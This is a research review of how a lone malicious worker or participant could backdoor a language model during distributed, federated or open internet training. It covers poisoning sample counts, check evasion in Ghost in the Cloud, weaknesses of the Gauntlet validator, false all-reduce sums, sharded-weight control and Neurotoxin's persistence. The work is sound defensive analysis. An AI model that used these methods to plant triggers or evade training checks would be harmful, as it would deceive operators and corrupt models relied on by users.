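Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW may weaken the protection from dilution. AdamW is based on Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its squared gradient. Adam moves the weight by η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v makes the step depend much more on a gradient's size relative to that weight's recent gradients than on its absolute size.

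Take a weight that matters only when the trigger is present, such as one of the numbers that represent a rare token at the model's input. Its gradient is zero until one worker trains on a poisoned document and sends g, which averaging reduces to g/N. With common settings, m becomes 0.1·g/N and v becomes 0.05·(g/N)². The size of the step is then

η · 0.1·(g/N) / √(0.05·(g/N)²) ≈ 0.45 · η

N has cancelled out. The weight moves as far as it would if every worker in the cluster had sent g. (Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so this fails if g/N is extremely small.)

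This calculation is new and covers only weights that honest text doesn't update. For most weights, honest gradients keep v large, so the worker's influence stays diluted. A backdoor has to connect the trigger to a behaviour, which probably involves many shared weights. Any estimate of how much Adam helps a lone worker overall is therefore conjecture.

There is some evidence that Adam helps models learn rare things. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and tracked the loss separately for common and rare tokens. Adam reduced the loss on rare tokens, while plain gradient descent made no progress on them.

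*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) reports the opposite effect for rare tokens that the model has to produce. Each step without the token pushes its probability down slightly, and the occasional step with it pushes the probability up strongly. But v is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward push. During the long gap afterwards, v falls and Adam enlarges the small downward pushes.

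In Kar's simplified model, the token appears at regular intervals. If the gap between appearances is as long as v's memory (about 20 steps with common settings), the token's probability settles at 77% of its true frequency. If the gap is ten times longer, it settles at 3%. Plain gradient descent doesn't have this bias.

This would mainly hinder a backdoor whose output is rare, such as an invented web address. It would hinder a switch to German less, because that uses common tokens. Kar also studied how often the model predicts a token overall, but a backdoor depends on what the model predicts after one particular trigger. Adam therefore probably makes rare triggers easier to learn and may make rare outputs harder to learn, but neither paper tested a backdoor.

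### Harder behaviours need more poison

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. Souly and colleagues acknowledge much the same, since they studied simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, without realistic post-training.

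The closest test of something more harmful supports the objection about the number. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, no agent ran the command in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger tested. The researchers ran each combination once and measured the backdoor after post-training, so it may have formed and then disappeared.

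With poison at 0.1% of the tokens, the result was very different. One trigger, any file path containing a particular company's name, made the 4-billion-parameter model produce the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of individual attempts. Another trigger, a string of unusual characters, worked for only 10.5% of prompts, though Hu and colleagues tested it inside unrelated tasks, which is probably harder. Writing the poisoned documents differently cut the file-path trigger's rate from 92.7% to 3.2%, so the share of poison is only part of what determines success.

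These runs used AdamW and global gradient clipping, and neither prevented the backdoor. Each model was trained by 8 or 16 honest data-parallel workers, and the poison was in the training data.

A fine-tuning experiment in *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, but its backdoor needed more of them. The backdoor made a 4-billion-parameter agent misuse its tools. In 161 runs, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common at about 1,000. Souly and colleagues needed only tens of examples for their fine-tuning backdoors. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" when clean data grows and the behaviour stays the same, but it differs between backdoors.

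The next table converts the published shares into cluster sizes. The last column gives the largest cluster in which one worker could poison that share of the text by poisoning its whole slice.

| Experiment | Share of poison | Result | Largest cluster (workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | Gibberish backdoor worked | 620,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million | 0.0035% | Gibberish backdoor worked | 29,000 |
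| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, unusual characters | 0.0005% | Command for 1.4% of prompts | 200,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, 1.7 billion, unusual characters | 0.025% | Command for 20.8% of prompts | 4,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, company name | 0.1% | Command for 92.7% of prompts | 1,000 |
| *Poisoning the Genome* | 0.35% | First signs of a backdoor | 290 |

These are again inferences from poisoned data. The 1.4% and 20.8% figures each come from a single run. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 20 times as much poison as in the 1.4% run, so the 1.4% figure is mostly noise. If the effect depends on the amount of poison rather than its share of the data, the cluster sizes would also grow with the length of the run. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% was 100 million tokens. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, one worker in 100,000 would process that many.

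There is little evidence from larger models. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English and French models, describes deliberate language-switching backdoors in models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The triggers worked more than 98% of the time in the two larger models and more than 89% of the time in the smallest. But each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times as many as in the 250-document runs, so the result shows that a 24-billion-parameter model can learn such a backdoor but not how few samples it needs.

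## One malicious participant in language-model training across sites

Organisations that train a model together over the internet can't exchange gradients at every step because their connections are too slow. Each participant trains alone for a while and then reports the total change in its weights (a pseudo-gradient), as in federated learning. Researchers have tested a single attacker on language models in this setting, and one large run has let strangers join. These are the closest direct tests of a lone malicious worker, although they involved only tens of participants.

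Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the open run, in which volunteers trained a model with 72 billion parameters. In each round, every participant trained its own copy for 30 steps, and for most of the run the new shared model was the plain average of these copies. (To save bandwidth, participants sent only the largest 1.6% of the entries and carried most of the remainder over to later rounds.)

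Those 30 private steps let an attacker check that a backdoor works in its own copy before submitting anything.

### Switching off refusals

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) showed that malicious participants can undo a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests. A model that answers any harmful request is easy to notice, though. In the attack from *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the model stops refusing only when a secret trigger is present.

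They considered a server with two checks on each participant's update:

- **Task Performance Check.** The server tests the updated model on ordinary tasks and rejects an update that makes it worse.
- **Malicious Output Scrutiny.** The server sends the updated model harmful requests and looks for harmful answers.

Both checks worked well against a crude attack. To evade them, the attacker trained its copy to keep its ordinary skills and to keep refusing when the trigger was absent. A single participant then had an attack success rate of 80% across three safety-aligned models, and the checks caught it only 7% of the time. A co-author's summary lists the model families as LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral and gives slightly different figures of 74% to 93% success and under 5% detection. A 2025 workshop version by Tang and colleagues reported over 70% success on two LLaMA models, but attributed it to "a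 few attackers".

The published summaries give these rates without the number of participants, rounds or local steps, so the attacker's share can't be calculated from them. The co-author's summary mentions training in the style of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that at most 14 approved participants trained together. One participant in 14 contributes about 7% of the average, roughly 70 times the share of one worker in 1,000. If Tang's experiments were of similar size, they tested an attacker far stronger than a lone worker in a large cluster.

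The backdoor was also easy to plant. Souly and colleagues estimated that about 30 poisoned examples are enough to make a chat model answer harmful requests after a trigger. Participants were also fine-tuning a finished model, which can already answer the requests it refuses.

A detection rate of 7% may be more useful than it sounds. If it applies to each update, and the server bans a participant after one detection, an attacker who needs ten rounds has a 52% chance of being caught. That figure assumes the rounds are independent, which is doubtful because an update that passes the checks once will probably pass them again. Adopting such a ban would also require knowing how often the checks flag honest participants.

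### One attacker among 16

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) is clearer about the attacker's share, which was one node in 16. The nodes formed a network without a central server. In each round, every node trained on its own data, sent its result to its neighbours and averaged what it received with its own. The malicious node tried to make the others' models refuse any request that contained a trigger word.

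Although no honest node trained on a poisoned example, the worst-affected one refused 78% of triggered prompts by the last round, compared with 5% in a run without an attacker. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the attacker's direct neighbours refused an average of 48% to 63% of triggered prompts.

The attacker had more influence than its share of the nodes (one in 16, or 6%) suggests. A node with four neighbours, for example, averages five models, so a malicious neighbour supplies a fifth of the result. The attacker also ignored everything it received, so averaging never pulled its model back towards those of the honest nodes.

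For the first twelve rounds, the success rate on the worst-affected node was almost the same as in the run without an attacker, but then it climbed sharply. Presumably the weights were moving towards the backdoor from the start, and the behaviour appeared only when they had moved far enough. An operator who tests for a backdoor early in a run and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that an attack is failing.

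Biswas and colleagues then built a defence called Chorus, which tests a model's behaviour. A node gives the received model a few example questions and answers, including a refusal of a question containing an arbitrary word such as "Placid". It then asks the model a different question containing the same word. A model with a refusal backdoor copies the example refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though the word isn't the attacker's trigger. All the nodes that received the model share their scores and vote. A second test looks for memorised refusal sentences.

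Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's updates in the main setting, but together they missed none. Chorus cut the neighbours' average success rate to at most 2.2% and rejected at most 4.7% of the honest models. An earlier method that looks for unusual directions and signs in the weights rejected over a third of the honest models and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Weights may still reveal an attack, since *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can pick out malicious participants from their weights.

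Chorus would be hard to use in a cluster because it needs a model whose behaviour has visibly changed, and a single gradient changes behaviour very little. It also checks specifically for refusals, so it might miss a backdoor that removes them.

### Weak poison in many places

Small contributions to a backdoor can add up across participants as well as over time. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested this with ten honest participants, some of which had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. Over 100 rounds, the participants fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat models to answer factual questions. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a rare string such as "cf".

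| Participants with poison | Poison in their data | Poison in all the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 93% to 99.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |

The third column assumes that all participants held equal amounts of data.

Zhao and colleagues explain why a small amount of poison can succeed in terms of signal and noise, since all affected participants push the weights in roughly the same backdoor direction. They measured the ratio of the combined update's squared length along that direction to the squared length of the rest. The ratio rose roughly linearly with the number of affected participants, up to half of all participants. In a simple model, a squared length should rise faster than linearly, so the measured relationship isn't a safe guide to cases where far fewer than one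 in ten participants are affected.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to a lone worker. One participant in ten, with a tenth of its data poisoned, had practically no effect after 100 rounds. This seems to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

Local training may explain some of the difference. A participant with many poisoned examples can learn the backdoor partway through its local training, after which further poisoned examples produce almost no gradient. Averaging then divides that participant's change by ten. This would also explain why spreading 2% poison across all participants worked better than concentrating twice as much poison in four of them. A cluster worker doesn't have this problem because it computes each gradient on the shared model,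 so its poisoned examples keep producing a backdoor gradient until the shared model has learned the behaviour.

The fine-tuning method probably matters too. The participants used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A. If one participant changes them by b and a, its own product changes by

bA + Ba + ba

If the server averages the matrices separately and the other participants leave them unchanged, the shared product changes by

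(bA + Ba)/N + ba/N²

The last term shrinks with the square of the number of participants, so LoRA can dilute a lone participant's influence more than ordinary training does. This calculation ignores the honest participants' changes.

The attacker in *Ghost in the Cloud* could also choose all of its data and training methods, unlike an honest participant with some bad examples. Zhao's result is therefore better evidence about careless data collection than about the most one malicious participant can do.

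Krum kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the participants had poisoned data. Baruch and colleagues had found Krum the easiest rule to exploit, but their attacker designed its gradient to look central, whereas Zhao's participants sent whatever updates their data produced.

### A run open to strangers

Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs, Nvidia chips made for AI training, could contribute to Covenant-72B without approval. Participants earned payments through a blockchain called Bittensor. The system averaged together at most 20 contributions in each round, and the mean number was 16.9. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run, which processed about 1.1 trillion tokens.

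One contributor therefore supplied 5% to 6% of a typical update. In Meta's run on 98,000 GPUs, supplying a twelfth of an update required 8,192 GPUs, but in Covenant-72B an outsider could supply a twentieth with eight GPUs. A participant also processed about 11.8 million tokens in a single round, 28 times the combined length of the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. A single round may still not be enough to plant a backdoor, since Souly's models were trained on the poisoned documents over many separate updates.

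The system for choosing contributors is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it with an earlier model of 1.2 billion parameters. A machine called a validator applies one participant's pseudo-gradient Δ (here the old weights minus the new ones) to the model and measures how much the loss L falls on a random sample D of training text:

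LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. The multiplier β makes the test step smaller than the real one, because a single contribution is noisier than an average. Scores still vary a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks the participants it has tested and updates a long-term rating for each.

A second score guards against participants who copy someone else's work. Each participant receives its own slice of text, and its contribution should lower the loss on that slice more than on other text. Quick checks also screen for late or badly formatted submissions and for participants whose copy of the model has fallen behind.

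Testing every update would take a lot of computation. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators could compare only five participants per round, while the system averaged updates from the 15 with the best ratings. A participant with a good record could therefore send a harmful update before its rating fell. An enormous update would do the most harm, so Gauntlet also controls length. The earlier run rescaled every update to the same length, while Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to their median length.

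Suppose five participants send updates of length 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50. The median is 1.0. Scaling the last update down to that length reduces how far it can move the average from 10 to 0.2. The scaling prevents model replacement in one round, unless the backdoored model is about as close to the shared model as an honest participant's model is.

Capping the length of each update only partly limits an attacker's influence, because honest updates partly cancel when averaged. If 20 contributors each send an update of length 1, the attacker's part of the average has length 0.05. If the honest updates point in unrelated directions, the average has length about 0.22, so the attacker's part is 22% as long as the average. If half of each honest update's squared length lies in a shared direction, the average has length about 0.72, and the attacker's part is only 7% as long. Lidin and colleagues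 don't report how similar the real updates were.

### What loss scores leave untested

Gauntlet rewards contributions that improve prediction of ordinary text. If a backdoor's trigger is rare, the validator's random samples would hardly ever contain it, so a participant that did useful work and also trained on a few poisoned documents might score almost as well as an honest one. It would also pass the assigned-data check if it trained on its assigned slice as well as the poisoned documents.

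*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* describes random checks in which another machine repeats a worker's calculation. These checks wouldn't fit Gauntlet, which encourages participants to process extra text and improve their training settings, so a validator has no single correct result to compare against.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious behaviour. Its payments deter participants who want to be paid for doing nothing but give little protection against someone willing to earn the reward through real work while planting a backdoor. Gauntlet also pays one strong participant more than several weak ones. This discourages people from registering many times, but an attacker might accept lower pay to control more than a twentieth of the average.

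The Covenant-72B report describes no attack on the run. It says that Gauntlet excluded submissions that looked poor or copied, and that an average of 24.4 participants submitted work each round, with work from 16.9 of them used. The finished model did well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is good evidence that open participation can produce a capable model. Those tests wouldn't reveal a secret trigger, so the run is weak evidence about whether the model is free of backdoors.

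### From 20 participants to thousands

A simple calculation shows why results with tens of participants are hard to extend. It is new and does not come from these papers. Suppose N participants average their models each round and the attacker always submits the same backdoored model, X. If honest training neither helps nor hinders the backdoor, each round closes 1/N of the remaining distance between the shared model and X. After T rounds, the shared model has covered

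1 − (1 − 1/N)^T

of the distance. Halfway takes about 0.69 × N rounds, or 14 rounds for 20 participants and 693 for 1,000. Dilution slows the attacker but doesn't stop it.

If each round of honest training removes a small fraction r of the progress, the shared model settles at about 1/(1 + rN) of the distance.

| Participants (N) | Rounds to halfway, no resistance | Final progress, r = 0.1% | Final progress, r = 1% |
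|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 99% | 92% |
| 20 | 14 | 98% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 693 | 50% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 9% | 1% |

Resistance of 1% per round would be very hard to detect in an experiment with 20 participants, since the attacker still gets 84% of the way. With 1,000 participants, the same resistance limits the attacker to 9%. A high success rate among 10 or 20 participants therefore can't show whether the attack would work among thousands. Behaviour can also change suddenly once the weights have moved far enough, as in Biswas's results, so an attacker that gets 9% of the way may have no visible effect.

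The calculation could overestimate the attacker's influence, because a limit on length may prevent the attacker from submitting X in full. If X is below that limit, the calculation could instead underestimate the influence, because the attacker could aim beyond X to make up for the resistance.

A cluster also combines contributions more often than these runs do. The published figures for Covenant-72B imply about 5,500 rounds and 92,000 contributions in total. A cluster of 1,000 workers would produce a billion gradients in a million steps, and its operator could examine only a tiny fraction of them in detail.

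The tests across sites show that one participant with a share of several per cent can put a backdoor into a language model that others train honestly, and that checks of ordinary performance may not detect it. For one worker in thousands, the missing measurement is resistance, meaning how much of a rare-trigger backdoor honest training removes in each step. *Ghost in the Cloud* and Chorus can't provide a precise enough measurement, because with so few participants even fairly strong resistance makes little difference to the result.

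## When a worker also sums gradients and stores weights

Averaging dilutes only the gradient that a worker contributes. In most clusters, the same machines also add up the gradients, update the weights and save copies of the model, and averaging doesn't shrink errors in those jobs. A worker with a tiny share of the average may therefore completely control a small part of the model.

### Ring all-reduce with four workers

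All-reduce could send every gradient to one central server, but that server would become a bottleneck in a large cluster. In ring all-reduce, a common alternative, each worker sends data only to the next worker in a circle. Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr (2026), in *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce*, explain it with four workers. Each splits its gradient into four chunks, which cover different weights. Suppose the workers' gradients for one weight in the first chunk are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1:

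| Step | What happens | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1 sends 0.9 to worker 2, which adds 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Worker 2 sends the total to worker 3, which adds 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Worker 3 sends the total to worker 4, which adds 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 4 to 6 | Worker 4 sends the final total to worker 1, which passes it to worker 2, which passes it to worker 3 | 4.0 |

The other three chunks travel round the ring at the same time from different starting points, so each worker finishes the sum for a quarter of the weights. With N workers, each finishes 1/N of the sums. The method is popular because each worker sends less than twice the gradient's size in data, however many workers there are.

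If worker 4 passed on −8 instead of 4.0, every worker would divide by four and apply an average gradient of −2. The lemma by Blanchard and colleagues shows that one worker can set the average to any value if it knows the sum of the honest gradients. In a ring, a worker knows this sum for the chunk it finishes. Worker 4 receives 2.9, the total from everyone else, before it adds its own gradient. A limit on the length of each worker's gradient wouldn't catch a false total unless another machine also checked the addition.

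Salpekar and colleagues use a ring to connect the GPUs in the same position in Meta's 12 replicas. Each GPU finishes a twelfth of the gradient sums for the slice of the model it holds. If a model with two trillion weights were divided evenly, each of the run's 98,304 GPUs would finish the sums for about 20 million weights.

### Sole charge of part of the weights

In the simplest form of data parallelism, every worker stores the whole model and updates every weight itself. *ZeRO* (2019) reports that typical training with Adam takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, 12 of them for the optimizer state (Adam's two running averages and a high-precision copy of the weight). ZeRO saves memory by making each of N workers store and update only 1/N of the optimizer state. It can also divide the gradients and the weights among the workers. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, dividing all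 three cuts the memory needed on each GPU from 120 GB to 1.9 GB.

According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), many training frameworks have adopted ZeRO, including PyTorch, which calls its version fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). As in Nvidia's arrangement, each worker fetches the others' weights only when it needs them. After computing gradients, the worker receives the summed gradient for its own slice of the weights, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, and updates only that slice.

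With full sharding and no second replica, no other worker repeats that update. Any change the owner makes to its slice, accidental or deliberate, reaches every other worker when they next collect the weights. In the 64-GPU example, each worker owns about 117 million weights. Honest training is also less able to undo the change. The honest workers' gradients would normally pull a displaced weight back, but here the owner has to apply the correction. If it didn't, the rest of the model could only adapt around the altered weights.

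Meta's design is safer in this respect, because 12 GPUs, one in each replica, make the same update to each slice. If one GPU makes a wrong update, the error directly affects only its own replica, which contributes a twelfth of the next gradient.

Only one replica writes the weights and optimizer state to permanent storage, usually every 100 steps. An error in that replica would enter the saved model undiluted, and all the replicas would load it if the whole run restarted. A failed replica also copies its state from a healthy one when it rejoins.

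The operator could compare the 12 copies using checksums, which are short values calculated from the data. Altenbernd and Wiesner point out that an earlier proposal of this kind misses errors in the gradients, because all-reduce spreads those errors to every copy. Comparing checksums would miss a false sum for the same reason.

| Worker's task | Part of the model an error affects | Dilution | Would comparing replicas reveal it? |
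|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing a gradient | Every weight it computes a gradient for | 1/N | No |
| Finishing a sum | Its chunk | None | No |
| Updating weights that no other worker stores | Its slice | None | No, there is nothing to compare |
| Updating weights that other replicas also store | Its slice, in one replica | None within that replica | Yes |
| Saving the model | Whatever it saves | None | Only if the comparison includes the saved copy |

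A worker doesn't choose which weights it stores, and in a cluster of thousands, its slice may be less than 0.1% of the model. It is unclear whether control over such a small slice is enough to plant a backdoor.

### Seven faulty servers at Meta

Hardware faults show that one machine can affect shared weights in this way. Silent data corruption often comes from chip defects, and Meta (2025) says tracing it to a particular device takes extensive engineering.

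Salpekar and colleagues recorded what interrupted a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, and engineers traced them to seven servers. That averages about five interruptions per server, so at least some servers disrupted training repeatedly.

In one case, 32 neighbouring weights jumped by more than 10 million. All were in a single expert in one layer of a two-trillion-parameter model, so the fault hit one weight in 62 billion. The engineers worked out which server was responsible for those weights and identified the fault with diagnostic tools.

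The server probably corrupted the weights while updating, storing or sending them, since a bad gradient alone is unlikely to explain such a large jump. An optimizer such as Adam moves a weight by at most a few times the learning rate in one step, and the learning rate is usually far below 1, so even an enormous gradient wouldn't move a weight by 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues don't report which operation failed, so this explanation is an inference.

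The engineers noticed some numerical faults because they produced NaNs ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), and others when they evaluated the model. Finding the cause then took several hours to several days of manual work. A server that stops is easier to find than one that keeps running and returns wrong numbers. Meta's tool for diagnosing jobs that hang completes an analysis in under five seconds, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberate tests.

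Meta later built a test that runs the same training on different servers and compares the results. This only works if identical inputs give exactly the same outputs, so the engineers had to turn off some speed optimisations. The test should find defective servers, but a malicious server could behave correctly while being tested.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google checks for faults during training. The system immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip to locate the error. It repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real hardware corruption in 6% of those, or about one step in 6,700. This figure excludes errors too subtle to trigger a repeat.

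Meta's case shows that one machine can change a model's weights without dilution, but not that it can choose what the model learns. The thirty-two weights with values in the millions were accidental and easy to notice, whereas a backdoor needs coordinated changes that leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact.

### What silent errors do to a model

Ma and colleagues, who found that weights drifted on faulty servers during pretraining, also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on six question-answering tasks. On most faulty servers, the model scored about as well as on a healthy one. Its individual answers changed, but no more than they did when the researchers shuffled the training data differently.

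One server was an exception. Its loss rose sharply near the end of training on one task, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% on a healthy server. The same server produced normal results on other tasks. Two other servers had similar spikes in the middle of training, but their models recovered.

Each server also updated and stored all the weights itself, so these results are better evidence of what a worker can do to its own slice of the weights than of the effect its gradient has in a large cluster.

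Altenbernd and Wiesner deliberately flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of a healthy GPU. Faults in the gradient computation could raise the gradient's length from about 2 to anywhere between 100 and 10^19. Global gradient clipping usually kept training going. Without it, one corrupted gradient could push Adam's running average of squared gradients to infinity, and the affected weights then stopped changing.

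Clipping can also make things worse, because if the gradient's length is infinite, clipping divides by infinity and sets the whole gradient to zero. One faulty replica in a data-parallel run could therefore waste every replica's work on that step. Altenbernd and Wiesner describe this risk but tested only a single GPU.

They also built a detector that flags sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats those steps. In the smallest model, frequent faults raised the loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. The losses of the two larger models also returned to normal. The detector slowed training by about 1%.

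Other studies differ somewhat on which faults have lasting effects. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, mostly had brief effects. *TrainSDC* found persistent effects when errors hit the calculation of queries and keys, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. The paper's protection method, which includes repeating that calculation, lengthened training by 1.65% to 6.76%. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* used real faulty hardware to test limits on individual gradient entries. The limits reduced the harm but didn't prevent NaNs, and they could worsen training on healthy machines.

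These safeguards mostly check for large or sudden errors. An attacker could make changes of ordinary size, so a high detection rate for accidents doesn't imply a high detection rate for attacks.

### Checking sums made by untrusted machines

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* proposes an all-reduce that tolerates Byzantine workers. Besides the random checks of gradients, it includes a test of whether workers combine them correctly. Each worker still combines one part of the gradient, but it receives every worker's version of that part separately and uses centred clipping instead of plain averaging. The other workers then test its result without downloading all the separate versions.

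For example, if four workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, their plain average is 1.0. The differences from it are −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, which add up to zero. If the machine doing the adding reports 1.2 instead, the differences are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, which add up to −0.8. Each worker can calculate its own difference, so the group can detect the false result. With centred clipping, the differences from the correct result also add up to zero once each has been shortened to the permitted length.

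A real gradient has millions of entries, so each worker condenses its differences into one number by taking their inner product with a random vector. The workers choose this vector together after the machine that adds the gradients has published a fingerprint of its result, so that machine can't design an error that the test will miss. Malicious workers could still send false numbers to cover for one another, but the random checks should eventually expose them. A worker that makes a false accusation is banned.

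The method assumes that fewer than half the workers are malicious and that the same ones are malicious throughout. Every worker must have access to all the training data, sign its messages and be able to reproduce another worker's gradient exactly.

In the largest experiment, 31 of 64 machines pretraining ALBERT-large were malicious. The system banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. Each of the two attacks was tested once. On 16 machines, the clipping took less than 3% of each step's time, or 4% during an attack. The extra data each worker handles doesn't grow with the model, but it rises with the square of the number of workers. With 1,000 workers, that is on the order of a million numbers per worker, which is small compared with a gradient with billions of entries.

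The attacks in these experiments used false gradients to disrupt training. The paper relies on mathematical analysis for false sums, and it didn't test backdoors.

Large companies would find some of the method's assumptions hard to meet. One is exact reproduction, which Meta had to turn off speed optimisations to achieve in its server test. The method also assumes that every worker has a full copy of the model and makes its own updates, so it doesn't protect weights that only one worker stores.

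*SENTINEL* (2026) covers a related case where each worker holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next worker. It compares those results with running averages from earlier steps. Random checks were not enough in this setting because some attacks could ruin training within a few steps, and repeating all the computation slowed training. The paper proves that undetected malicious workers hardly affect whether training converges, but a model with a backdoor can still converge.

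Updates to sharded weights should be easier to check than gradients, because repeating an update takes only a few operations per weight. But a second machine would need its own copy of the optimizer state to do this, and ZeRO saves memory by not storing such copies. Meta's 12 replicas already hold them, so comparing them after each update would add little work.

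## Whether a backdoor survives the remaining training steps

An operator may replace a compromised server halfway through a run without knowing it was compromised. The attacker can then no longer influence training, but the honest workers keep changing the weights for weeks or months. How much of the backdoor remains at the end depends on how much this later training changes the weights the backdoor relies on, and on how late in the run the attacker stayed active.

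### Why planted behaviour fades

Honest training can remove a backdoor without targeting it. For example, a backdoor may need a weight to be higher than honest training would leave it. If ordinary text also uses that weight, each honest update may push it back down. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason backdoors in federated learning rarely last long after the attacker stops participating.

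Backdoors that have little in common with honest data should therefore last longer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their striped-wall backdoor worked better than their green-car one, and suspected this was because honest participants' pictures looked more like green cars. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) supports this idea with a theorem about a simplified network in which only one layer learns. How much that network forgets a memorised text depends on the number of later training steps and on how similarly its neurons respond to the memorised text and the later ones.

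### Neurotoxin

Wang and colleagues made backdoors harder to remove by choosing inputs that honest participants rarely have. Zhang and colleagues instead had the attacker implant the backdoor in weights that honest participants rarely change. A small share of the weights accounts for most of the length of a typical honest gradient. The attacker identifies these weights from the previous round's shared update and changes only the others.

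They measured durability by lifespan:

lifespan = the largest t for which α(θ_t) > κ

Here t counts the rounds since the attacker left, α(θ_t) is the shared model's attack success rate in round t, and κ is a threshold, normally 50%. Later work such as *Chameleon* (2023) adopted this measure. The measure is a little crude, because a backdoor whose success rate settles at 45% has a short lifespan but still works almost half the time.

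In the main experiment, a small network learned to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Each round averaged updates from ten of 8,000 devices, and the attacker controlled one of the ten in at least 40 rounds. Forty was the fewest rounds an ordinary backdoor needed to reach 100% success on every set of triggers. The server limited the norm of each worker's update as tightly as it could without slowing honest training. The attacker supplied about 0.2% of all updates over the run, but a tenth of the average in each round it joined.

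The backdoors made the model complete phrases about nationalities ("People in Athens are") or roads ("Roads in Korea are") with an insult. The table gives their lifespans in rounds.

| Rounds attacked | Nationalities, ordinary | Nationalities, Neurotoxin | Roads, ordinary | Roads, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 67 | 18 | 54 |
| 60 | 18 | 110 | 63 | 147 |
| 80 | 44 | 197 | 124 | 235 |
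| 100 | 55 | 235 | 159 | 173 |

Once a 40-round attack ended, the ordinary nationality backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Attacking for longer produced a longer-lasting backdoor, even though 40 rounds had already brought the success rate to 100%. The success rate when the attack ends is therefore a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last.

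Zhang and colleagues also varied the conditions, using a third set of triggers about skin colour for most of these tests:

- **Attacking every other round.** With the same number of malicious updates spread over twice as many rounds, the lifespan fell from 17 to 11 rounds for the ordinary backdoor and from 70 to 51 for Neurotoxin.
- **Random noise.** When the server added a little noise to the weights, the lifespans fell to 13 and 41. Neurotoxin lost proportionally more, probably because its weights had hardly been moving before.
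- **Avoiding too many weights.** An attacker who avoided nearly half the weights had too little left to work with, and its backdoors faded much faster than ordinary ones.
- **More devices.** With 100 devices in each round and one attacker in 150 of the rounds, the lifespans were 56 and 154.

The last test is the closest to a large cluster. With ten devices per round and 100 rounds of attack, the same triggers had a lifespan of 108 under the ordinary attack and 173 under Neurotoxin. The attacker had a tenth of its earlier share of each average but attacked for 50% longer. Together, these changes halved the ordinary lifespan but shortened Neurotoxin's by only about a tenth. This should worry an operator who relies on dilution, although one in 100 is still a much larger share than one in several thousand.

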